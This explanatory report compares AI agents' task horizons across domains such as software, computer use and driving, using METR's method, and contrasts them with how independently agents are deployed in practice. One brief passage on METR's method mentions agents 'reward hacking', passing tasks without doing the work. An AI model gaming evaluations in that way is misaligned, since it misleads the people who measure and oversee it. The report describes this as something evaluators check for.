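# AI agents' task horizons by domain, and where agents are actually deployed with autonomy

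## What a task horizon measures and what deployed autonomy means

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, clicking through a web page or sending a message. A chatbot can explain why a program might be failing, but an agent can open the files, change the faulty line, run the tests and try again if they fail. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI's agent Codex by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, describes this change as users moving from asking questions to delegating tasks with many steps. No single definition of an agent is generally accepted. The one above comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It is useful because analysts can apply it to usage data by counting "tool calls", the actions an agent takes through its tools.

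AI agents can complete much longer tasks in some kinds of work than in others, and people also use them more for some kinds of work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by a "time horizon", the length of task an agent can complete. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the horizons for operating a computer by screen and mouse at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks. Anthropic measured use, and found that software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls on its public API, the interface customers use to build their own products on Claude. The first figure dates from July 2025 and the second from traffic in late 2025 and early 2026, so both describe older models than those now on sale. Coding ranks at or near the top on both measures, but that doesn't establish that people hand work to agents in proportion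 to what agents can do.

A domain is a family of similar tasks, such as software engineering, web browsing or customer service, but METR and Anthropic define domains differently, which complicates that conclusion. METR sorted tasks by benchmark, a standard set of test problems, so its domains include contest mathematics and computer use, which means operating software through its screen, mouse and keyboard rather than through code or a programming interface. Anthropic sorted tool calls by line of business, such as sales, finance or e-commerce. An agent that enters invoices into an accounting program by clicking through its menus belongs to computer use under METR's scheme and to finance under Anthropic's. METR's comparison has no separate horizon for finance or sales, so anyone comparing the two kinds of data has to work out how their categories correspond.

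### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Human task time is how long a skilled person needs to complete a task without AI. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation gets most of its figures by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. It then averages the times of those who succeed. These people have no prior context for the task, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who has worked on the project for years might finish it much sooner.

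An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the agent is predicted to complete half the time. To estimate it, METR runs the agent several times on each of many tasks, which take people anywhere from seconds to many hours, and fits a statistical curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is shorter. The method assumes that agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so a horizon means little where success hardly falls with task length.

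Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours, and a user gives it a bug that a newly hired developer would need two hours to find and fix. The agent has roughly an even chance of fixing it. If it succeeds, it may take only twenty minutes. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look fewer things up and often write in one go what a person would build up by trial and error. The two hours measure the bug's difficulty, not how long the agent ran or how long the user could safely have left it alone.

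An agent that runs for a long time is not necessarily doing a long task. If an agent worked through a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems over a weekend without stopping, METR would still class the job as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could have divided the work. In METR's sense, the parts of a long task depend on one another. Debugging a complex system is the typical example, because each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

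An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies by task. It completes some on every attempt, never completes others, and has mixed results on the rest. Nor can a user assume that every task shorter than the horizon is safe to hand over. METR (2026) warns against this assumption in a note on the limits of its own method, and adds that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

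METR's tasks are also more self-contained and better specified than most paid work, and a computer can score the result. An employee's ordinary task draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with the material. METR has begun to widen the range of its tasks. It published its newest measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

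Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed METR's horizons with a more flexible curve and found that equal multiples of human time do not correspond to equal steps in difficulty for an AI. If agents' horizon is 40 to 100 times shorter for using a mouse than for writing code, that ratio compares how long the tasks take humans. It does not mean that agents are 40 to 100 times worse at using a mouse, or show how much they would have to improve to close the gap.

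### How much agents do, and how independently

Discussions of autonomous agents "in deployment" often conflate deployment share with deployed autonomy. Deployment share is a domain's part of all agent activity. Analysts can count that activity in tool calls, tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), users or organisations, and the choice of unit can change the result. Deployed autonomy is how independently agents act in real use. It ranges from an agent doing exactly what a person has just told it to do, to an agent deciding for itself what to do and how, with nobody reviewing the action beforehand.

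A domain's share of agent activity can differ greatly from its share of unsupervised activity. Suppose a company's programmers share one coding assistant that makes 1,900 edits a day, and they approve every edit. The company also runs a hundred monitors, each of which watches a mailbox and sends one alert a day without prompting or review. If each edit and each alert counts as one tool call, coding accounts for 95% of the company's agent activity and none of its unsupervised activity. If we count agents instead of tool calls, coding's share is about 1%.

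The groups of actions that Anthropic scored as most independent included monitoring of this sort, by agents that watch email and alert staff to urgent business messages. Anthropic also acknowledges that a sample of tool calls gives extra weight to work that needs many of them in sequence, such as repeated edits to files. Its figure of nearly half therefore measures the volume of agent action, and could overstate coding's share of the agents companies have deployed or of the purposes they use them for.

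A natural way to measure an agent's independence is by what is left for the person to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from operator at the bottom to observer at the top. A collaborator, near the bottom, plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any point. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission for something consequential. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. On this scale, the staff who receive the mailbox alerts are close to observers, while the programmers who clear each edit have more control than an approver would.

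Programmers could give an agent more autonomy by changing a setting, without changing the model. This is why Anthropic treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment that depends on the model's behaviour, how the user supervises it and the design of the product. Other researchers use the word to mean ability. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy level as the most complex class of task at which it reaches a chosen success rate, which is similar to the time horizon. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics, distinguishes autonomy, which it defines as independence from the user, from capability, which it defines as performance on benchmarks. It also observes that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Such evaluations can't be used to test whether more capable agents are given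 more autonomy, because they measure autonomy by capability.

### Three limits on the domains that lag

The question is whether agents are deployed with autonomy mainly in the domains where their task horizons are longest, notably coding. Coding accounts for a large share of agents' tool calls, but this only partly answers the question, because people can use agents heavily in a domain and still supervise them closely.

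Long task horizons and light supervision might appear together in software without one causing the other, because both could result from work that is easy to check. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and developers reward its successes, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, as Newsroom America notes, and it works best where a computer can check the answer. A programmer can also run an agent's code to see whether it works, which Anthropic suggests makes the agent easier to trust.

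There are three possible explanations for why some domains lag, and more than one may apply to the same domain. A limit is binding if relaxing it, with everything else unchanged, would change how people use agents.

The simplest limit is capability, where the agent cannot do the task. If this is the main limit on independent use, such use should stay rare in domains with short horizons, even where agents have good access and mistakes do little harm. It should grow once better models lengthen those horizons.

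Under the integration limit, the agent could do the work but lacks access, context or a place in the workflow. Much of the difficulty is in connecting agents to software. *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage* (2026), a study of how ready software is for agents, points out that programs often expose only some of their features through a programming interface. A video editor may offer dozens of features on screen but only a handful to other software. Johnston and colleagues found that nearly everyone at OpenAI used Codex, while uptake elsewhere was lower and more uneven. The product is much the same in both places, so the model's ability is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though OpenAI's employees are not typical office workers. If integration is the binding limit, the same model should do far more unsupervised work in organisations that have connected it to their systems and records,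 and use should jump after they connect it, even if the model has not changed.

The stakes limit concerns errors that are too harmful or too hard to catch. Because of this limit, a 50% horizon can fail to show whether a task is worth delegating. Let S be the amount a success saves the user, C the amount a failure loses, and p the agent's chance of success. Delegation is worthwhile on average when p × S is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p is greater than C / (C + S). If a failure loses no more than a success saves, as when a test catches bad code within a minute, an agent that succeeds slightly more than half the time is worth using. If a failure loses fifty times as much as a success saves, the agent has to succeed more than 98% of the time. Checking the agent's output can reduce C, but Anthropic notes that this may take significant effort in law, medicine and finance. If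 stakes are the binding limit, we would expect people to keep approving actions that could do serious harm or are hard to check, even where agents are capable and well connected, and to let agents act alone when actions are easy to verify or undo.

It is hard to tell from a single failure whether an agent is limited by its ability, its access to software or the consequences of a mistake. Suppose a hospital's billing program works only through its screen, and an agent misreads a menu and enters the wrong charge. The agent lacked the ability to use the screen reliably, but it might have entered the charge correctly through a programming interface, had the vendor supplied one. The wrong charge may also go unnoticed until a patient complains. We would learn more by changing one condition. If the vendor adds the interface and the agent's entries become accurate, lack of access was holding back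 its performance. If the billing clerks still approve every entry after that, the likelier obstacle to autonomy is the consequences of a mistake.

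## How time horizons are estimated in different domains

To tell whether agents lag in a domain because they lack ability, we need a way to measure ability outside software. METR designed the time horizon for software and research tasks, and in July 2025 adapted it to other domains, including contest mathematics and self-driving. Both versions fit the same kind of curve to human times and agent scores, but the adapted version uses much sparser data, which limits how precisely we can compare horizons across domains.

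### From human times to a horizon

METR measures a task's length by taking the geometric mean of the times of the professionals who complete it. One very slow person raises the geometric mean less than they would raise an ordinary average. If three people need one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. The agent usually makes six to eight attempts at each task, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's staff also look for "reward hacks", in which an agent passes without doing the work.

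The curve that METR fits to these results comes from logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome. If t is the human time for a task and h is the agent's 50% horizon, the predicted chance of success is

P = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. It equals one half at zero, so the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task exactly as long as its horizon, h. The slope β determines how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of the time a human needs divides the odds of success (the chance of succeeding over the chance of failing) by e^β. Fitting the model means finding the values of h and β that make the agent's actual passes and failures most likely.

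Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6, which is about the average on METR's original tasks. Each doubling of task length divides its odds of success by 1.8, so it succeeds at about 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about 12 minutes, because 80% success means odds of four to one, which it reaches 2.3 doublings below its 50% horizon. If the slope were 1.2 and the 50% horizon still an hour, the 80% horizon would be 27 minutes and the agent would complete 8% of four-hour tasks.

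METR's publications use different logarithm bases. The July 2025 study equates a slope of 0.25 with a 1.28-fold change in the odds per doubling, which fits base 2, as in the formula above. METR's 2026 note on its modelling choices uses natural logarithms in its general formula for other levels of reliability. A slope of 0.6 in base 2 becomes about 0.87 in that formula, and using 0.6 without converting it gives an 80% horizon of 6 minutes instead of 12.

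Many of METR's tasks are variants of one another, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of the size of its family, according to the 2026 note. A family of twenty variants therefore counts about four and a half times as much as a single unique task, rather than twenty times. METR estimates its error ranges by repeatedly drawing families, tasks and attempts at random from its data and refitting the curve. The ranges are wide, often a factor of two in each direction, mainly because the result depends on which tasks are included.

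Multiple-choice tests need another adjustment because an agent can guess the right answer. METR adds a parameter c for the chance of a correct guess. It is one in four for a question with four options, one in a thousand for the AIME (an American mathematics contest with whole-number answers from 0 to 999), and zero where the agent has to write its own answer. The usual form of this correction is P = c + (1 − c) × σ(…). With this formula, an agent facing four-option questions at its horizon would score 62.5%, because it would work out half of them and correctly guess a quarter of the rest.

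### The first comparison across domains

METR's July 2025 study covered nine benchmarks and relied almost entirely on scores published by others. Most of these scores were a single percentage for the whole benchmark, which is not enough to determine both h and β. In such cases METR assumed β was 0.6, as on its own tasks, and searched for the horizon at which the curve's average prediction matched the agent's score.

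The assumed slope matters most for agents that score far from 50%. On a hypothetical benchmark with equal numbers of 15-minute, one-hour and four-hour tasks, an agent that scores 80% has a horizon of 6.8 hours if the slope, β, is 0.6, but 3.9 hours if it is 1.2. METR tested the shortcut on its own software tasks, where it could compare the results with those of the full method. The shortcut's estimates were usually within 25% of the full method's and always within a factor of two. The shortcut was less accurate on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems with a much steeper slope, where it overestimated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini. When a benchmark published separate scores for easy, medium and hard tasks, METR could estimate the slope instead of assuming it.

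The human times also varied in quality, as the table shows.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of the human times | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's original suite | Software and research | Timed professionals, with estimates for about 24 of 170 tasks | About 100 minutes |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | One researcher's typical times for easy, medium and hard problems | Within the range of roughly 50 to 200 minutes |
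| MATH | Contest mathematics | One researcher's timed attempts at 28 problems | Same range |
| Mock AIME | Harder contest mathematics | Estimates from the time limit of a three-hour exam | Same range |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | Average of two experts' times | Same range |
| OSWorld | Computer use from screen images | Lengths of demonstrations, adjusted for human failures | 40 to 100 times shorter |
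| WebArena | Tasks on websites | Published records of the tasks | 40 to 100 times shorter |
| Tesla's driver-assistance software | Driving | Distance between driver takeovers, converted to time | About 0.6 doublings a year |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video | No meaningful horizon |

Agents had similar horizons in programming, mathematics and science questions, roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and these were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were about fifty times shorter but growing at a similar rate. A fifty-fold gap is between five and six doublings, so at about four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind. METR based its horizon estimates on very little data and acknowledged that the one for OSWorld was especially uncertain.

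For driving, METR instead counted an hour without a driver takeover as success at an hour-long task, and assumed that takeovers were equally likely at every moment. If takeovers come every k minutes on average, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k), so the 50% horizon is about 0.69 × k. This horizon doubled about every 20 months, compared with about three months for Mock AIME. The data come from drivers' own records, and drivers may switch the system on only where they expect it to work well. The data also cover only Tesla's system, and METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead. The result is therefore better evidence that rates of progress can differ between domains than that self-driving in general improves slowly.

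### Where longer tasks are not harder

Agents do not always fail more often on tasks that take people longer. The slope measures how sharply a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and METR excluded a benchmark from its main comparison if more than half the models had a slope below 0.25. When the slope is low, a small change in success rate changes the horizon a lot. With a slope of 0.1, an agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed at 52% of half-hour tasks and 45% of four-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be a quarter of a second. If a new version did five percentage points better at every length around an hour, its horizon would roughly quadruple. With a slope of 0.6, the same improvement would lengthen the horizon by about a quarter.

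METR ran into this problem with video. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes long and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its accuracy would fall below 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes. To test whether the long videos merely contained more irrelevant footage, METR ran a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, on a benchmark that marks which parts of each video are relevant to the question. The model's success rate fell by less than one percentage point with each doubling of the relevant length, a decline too small to distinguish from zero.

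METR's explanation is that a longer video does not require more steps. A software task that takes people twice as long often has more necessary steps, and an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten in a row about 60% of the time and twenty about 36%. Answering a question about a film may require only the same two scenes whether the film lasts ten minutes or two hours, and a person with a video player can skip the rest.

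SWE-Lancer consists of freelance programming jobs with real prices, which should reflect how long the jobs take. But OpenAI's o1 did not do significantly worse on the expensive jobs. METR had no explanation for this, since the skills involved resemble those on benchmarks where human time predicts success well. In such cases, it recommends reporting the percentage of tasks the agent completes, or the share of the money it would earn, rather than converting the score into a horizon.

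The link between how long a task takes humans and how often models succeed at it can also weaken as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, human time seemed to predict the results of GPT-4 Turbo but not those of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did about as well on questions that took people a long time as on quick ones. The questions Gemini still missed may be hard for reasons unrelated to human time, or their answer keys may be wrong.

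Human time predicts difficulty well across METR's software tasks, but Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. This affects the comparison with computer use. In early 2025, the software horizon was 100 minutes and the computer-use horizon, fifty times shorter, was about two minutes. Much of the gap therefore lay in the 2-to-30-minute range, where extra human time added little difficulty on software tasks. Fithian's data do not include computer use, where the pattern may be different.

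### Software horizons since the comparison

The time horizons in the July 2025 study are now out of date. In early 2026 METR replaced its original suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks instead of 170 and 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. On these tasks METR estimated time horizons of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (95% interval 170 to 729 minutes). Horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

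Changing the suite also showed how much a horizon depends on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, while the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. All of these tasks came from software and related research, so we should expect at least as much sensitivity when two benchmarks come from different domains and authors.

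By March 2026, the suite was running out of difficult tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, said it was hard to tell agents apart at this level. The estimate also depended on a handful of tasks. When METR excluded tasks whose instructions or solutions were public, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR attributed most of the difference to a few machine-learning research problems at which the model was particularly good.

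Long horizons are hard to measure because fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes. The suite contains no task longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If an agent succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the data don't show where its success rate drops to half, and the estimate depends on the slope that METR fits to the shorter tasks. METR tested this by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes, when it had failed a few. This shortened its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the curve was steeper without the failures on easy tasks. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

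When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The result is best read as a horizon of at least 16 hours, because any more precise number would depend mostly on how METR extended the curve past its data.

The new suite that Kinniment and colleagues used in November 2026 raised this limit. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. However, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. In an earlier analysis, METR found that four-fifths of such estimates came within a factor of four of the true length, while four-fifths of single timed attempts came within a factor of three. The longest estimates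 are also the most likely to be too high, because overestimating a task's length can place it among the longest. This would exaggerate the horizons of the best agents.

Dividing a working week by 40 or 100 does not give a reliable estimate of today's horizon for computer use, because it assumes that horizons in both domains have kept growing at the same rate since early 2025. The July 2025 study could not show that they would.

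### Real work and domains without a curve

Kinniment and colleagues also gave models work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came close on the design task and was rated "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. METR had too few tasks of this kind to predict how quickly models will improve at them.

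OpenAI tested coding agents on its own employees' work in *Research acceleration* (2026), which examined how the agents speed up AI research and where they remain uneven. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. They also handled 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the part of the system that runs finished models. If the training-run checks and inference tasks took people equally long, a slope of 0.6 would imply a sixteen-fold difference in horizon between them. The tasks may well differ in length, but the example suggests that horizons could vary greatly within software at a single company.

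Some critics think METR's horizons are misleading because its tasks differ from real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to calculate how long a task agents complete 80% of the time. Faisal reports 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Projections from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to mark them, while actual work is messier.

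The direction of this finding is credible, since METR also finds that agents do worse on messy tasks, but the size of the ratio is less certain. Naam compared the internal data with horizons inferred from the models' scores on an index of many other benchmarks, not with horizons METR had measured for the same models, so errors in the projection also affect the ratio. The ratio also depends on the choice of an 80% success rate. An agent that completes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of somewhat more than two hours. An 80% horizon of 16 minutes would be about an eighth of that, whereas a slope of 0.6 gives a fifth. Success on real work may fall more gradually with task length, perhaps because employees sometimes assign short tasks that are vague or impossible. If more than a fifth of the short tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon, however capable. Naam lists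 impossible tasks among the objections to the analysis.

In other domains, the evidence often does not include a time horizon. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual office tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models that lead its index of AI capabilities. The results show that models still fell short in November 2026, but not whether the shortfall was greater on longer tasks. Fithian also cites Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found that the time a task takes humans poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If so, a single horizon for office work might not mean much even if someone collected the data to estimate it.

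METR's software suite includes cybersecurity tasks, and its headline horizon combines them with programming and machine learning tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the method, suggests that some agents may score low on two-to-four-hour tasks because Anthropic is reluctant to train models in cybersecurity, rather than because of the tasks' length. If an agent had a long horizon in programming and a much shorter one in cybersecurity, the combined figure would describe neither well.

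One estimate for a physical task comes from a main author of the original paper, who wrote for METR about nine months after the paper was published. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes, when the best agents had software horizons of several hours. One chore cannot represent all physical work, and newer models have since replaced this one, but the comparison fits METR's expectation that horizons across the economy vary by several orders of magnitude.

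### How far the comparison holds

METR's July 2025 study could include a domain only if it already had a benchmark with public scores for many leading agents and some indication of how long the tasks take humans. Tasks like these are usually cheap to run and easy to score, so developers can also train agents on them. METR thinks this favours domains in which AI is already good. The benchmarks test hardly any of the skills required for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Benchmark authors also tend to choose tasks that are just beyond current agents but may be feasible in a year or two, so a horizon may partly reflect how difficult the authors wanted their test to be.

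Clean tasks probably make agents look better in every domain, though not by the same amount. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when reviewers judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. A program that passes its tests may still be badly organised or lack documentation, but for a task like changing a setting on a screen, the automatic check may cover almost everything the user wanted. If so, software horizons would overstate useful ability by more than computer-use horizons do, and the gap between them would be smaller on actual work than on the benchmarks. Computer-use horizons could also be the more overstated of the two, because real offices have unfamiliar programs and interruptions that a computer-use benchmark leaves out.

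Time horizons also depend on which people are timed. METR times people who are new to each software task. If a regular member of the team needed only a third of the time, measuring against that person would cut the same agent's horizon to a third. The times for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, are estimates for an engineer who already knows the code. OSWorld's times are the lengths of demonstrations, which may show people who already know where to find the right menu. METR also lengthened the OSWorld times by 38% to account for people who failed. It did not do this for its own software tasks, because many of the failures on those tasks had causes that would not affect an AI, such as a lack of relevant expertise or effort. This difference probably makes software horizons look slightly short compared with OSWorld's.

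ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, measured how much such choices affect the software figures. Accounting for people's failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. Shifting all the human times by as much as people typically differ from one another changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts every model's horizon by the same factor. Estimates of growth within a domain are therefore more reliable than comparisons between domains, whose errors may differ.

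Even so, errors of this size would not reverse the order METR found in 2025. If the software times were 2.3 times too long, the computer-use times were 2.3 times too short, and the assumed slope added another twofold error in the same direction, the gap would shrink from 40 to 100 times to roughly four to nine times. Software would still be well ahead, but closing the gap would take two or three doublings of the computer-use horizon instead of five or more. Nobody has a similar estimate for the effects of messy tasks and benchmark selection. METR says it does not know how large the difference between benchmarks and real work is, or whether it grows over time.

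## Why computer use and web browsing trail coding

METR estimated in 2025 that agents' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use than for software tasks. If a lack of ability explains this lag, newer agents should still fail at computer-use tasks in benchmarks, where they generally have the programs they need and their mistakes harm nobody.

OSWorld, the benchmark behind METR's estimate, no longer shows much of a lag. Its desktop tasks take people a median of about two minutes. By August 2026, the top system completed 90.2% of the tasks in a revised version, and Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). These scores show that agents can do brief tasks on a screen, but not whether they can do work that takes a person several hours.

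### Longer work on the same kind of desktop

XLANG Lab and its collaborators released a harder version in June 2026. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a human about 1.6 hours. Agents work with ordinary desktop programs and 31 websites that the researchers host, including an email inbox, a bank and a team chat.

One task is to claim travel expenses for a conference. The agent must find the account codes in a policy document, collect receipts from the inbox and check them against bank charges. It also needs an employee number, which appears only in an earlier claim. One agent worked for 493 steps and submitted a claim that earned 76% of the available points. It made small mistakes about the location for the daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments.

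Tasks average about 27 checkpoints. The partial score is the average share of points an agent earns, while strict completion counts only the tasks on which it passes every checkpoint. Epoch AI charts strict completion, which is also the better guide to whether someone could delegate a task without checking the work, although a user might prefer correcting a claim that scored 76% to starting from nothing.

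The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned a partial score of 54.8%. Leading agents scored about 80% on the original OSWorld. More computation mainly helped agents finish what they had started. Opus 4.8 generated six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5, and its partial score was only five points higher, but it completed 20.6% of tasks compared with 13.0% for GPT-5.5. Running Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task.

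The researchers also published strict completion by task length for four models, which did not include Opus 4.8.

| Human time | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 20.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 9.5% | 0% |
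| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For the two strongest models, success rates fell slowly as task length increased to a little over two hours, then dropped sharply. Their low scores on the shortest tasks are more surprising, because these models had time horizons of many hours on software tasks.

### How much does length explain?

A rough calculation shows what horizon these scores imply. Suppose that every task takes the median time of 96 minutes and that success follows METR's logistic curve with a slope of 0.6. If p is the share of tasks an agent completes, its 50% horizon h in minutes is given by

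log₂ h = log₂ 96 + ln(p / (1 − p)) / 0.6.

Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of tasks when it took one action at a time and 18.2% when it could send several actions together. These scores imply horizons of about 12 and 17 minutes. Agents with these horizons should complete 31% to 38% of half-hour tasks, but on tasks under 45 minutes, Opus 4.7 completed 20% and GPT-5.5 completed 24%.

The shortfall is suggestive but could be chance. The breakdown by length matches Opus 4.7's lower-scoring run, so the fairest comparison is between the predicted 31% and the observed 20%. With only 25 short tasks, an agent with a true success rate of 31% would complete five or fewer about one time in six. The predicted figure also falls to about 26% if each length band is given its own typical time instead of 96 minutes.

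Task length may explain most of the difference in scores between the two versions of OSWorld. An agent with a 12-minute horizon and the same slope would complete about 82% of two-minute tasks, close to leading agents' scores on the original benchmark.

Task length does not explain the gap between computer use and coding. METR estimated a software horizon of about 12 hours for the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6. On the same curve, an agent with that horizon would complete about 94% of half-hour software tasks. Half an hour of computer use must therefore involve difficulties that half an hour of programming does not. The software horizon is roughly 40 to 60 times as long as the computer-use horizon, which is within the range METR found in 2025, though both horizon estimates are uncertain.

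*OSWORLD 2.0* also compared how difficult tasks were for people and for agents. It classed a task as easy for people if it took less than 30 minutes, and easy for agents if five models had an average partial score above 70%. Of the tasks that were easy for people, only 11.1% were easy for agents and 44.4% were hard. The researchers concluded that time horizons measured on software tasks apply only partly to computer use.

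This finding is weaker than it looks. The percentages are consistent with a group of nine tasks, one of which was easy for agents. The five models also apparently included two that earned only about 22% of the points across the benchmark. If those two got their usual scores on a task, its average would stay below 70% even if the other three did it perfectly. The result shows that short tasks are not reliably easy for a mixed group of agents, but it is weaker evidence about the best ones.

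### What a screen makes harder

An agent that operates a screen receives a screenshot and responds with an action, such as a click at a particular position. After a pause, which was three seconds in these tests, it receives another screenshot. It doesn't see what happens in between. An agent in a terminal also alternates between observing and acting, but it works through text. It sends a command and reads the output, which doesn't change while the model decides on its next step. If the command fails, the terminal usually returns an error message.

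The longer an agent thinks after taking a screenshot, the more out of date the screenshot becomes, which causes trouble when the screen is moving. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent has to choose a suite in a Paris hotel while an advertisement drifts across the booking page. The agent finds the advertisement's close button in the screenshot, but the advertisement has moved by the time the agent clicks, so the click misses.

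*OSWORLD 2.0* goes too far in describing this as a limit of the architecture that extra reasoning cannot overcome. The researchers' own review of the runs shows that Claude Opus 4.7 got past the advertisement and reached the checkout. Only six of the 108 tasks involve a continuously changing screen, so this problem cannot account for most of the failures.

The researchers labelled each task with one or more of ten types of challenge. The table gives two models' partial scores on the tasks with each label.

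| Challenge | Tasks | What the agent has to do | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-source reasoning | 46 | Combine information from several files, programs or sites | 52.9% | 52.4% |
| Visual-spatial precision | 45 | Get shapes, positions or layouts right | 43.9% | 51.2% |
| Implicit-state inference | 43 | Work out facts that the instructions leave out | 50.4% | 47.3% |
| Multi-item state tracking | 43 | Keep track of many related items | 52.5% | 50.6% |
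| Conflict disambiguation | 39 | Choose between contradictory or outdated records | 48.0% | 51.4% |
| Multimodal editing | 30 | Edit images, video, audio or 3D models | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Tutorial following | 22 | Learn a procedure from a guide and apply it | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| Dynamic environment | 10 | Respond to new information that changes the task | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Streaming interaction | 6 | Act on a screen that keeps changing | 36.1% | 57.8% |
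| Proactive interaction | 6 | Recognise when to ask the user | 52.0% | 43.1% |

According to the researchers, agents are weakest when they have to recover hidden information and keep it up to date. A coding agent can often search an entire project with one command, but a computer-use agent sees only the windows that are open, so it has to open the rest and remember what it saw. In a task about purchase orders, a manager sends chat messages while the agent is filling in the form. One message raises the hardware budget from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. An agent that read the rules only at the start will fill in the form according to the old rules.

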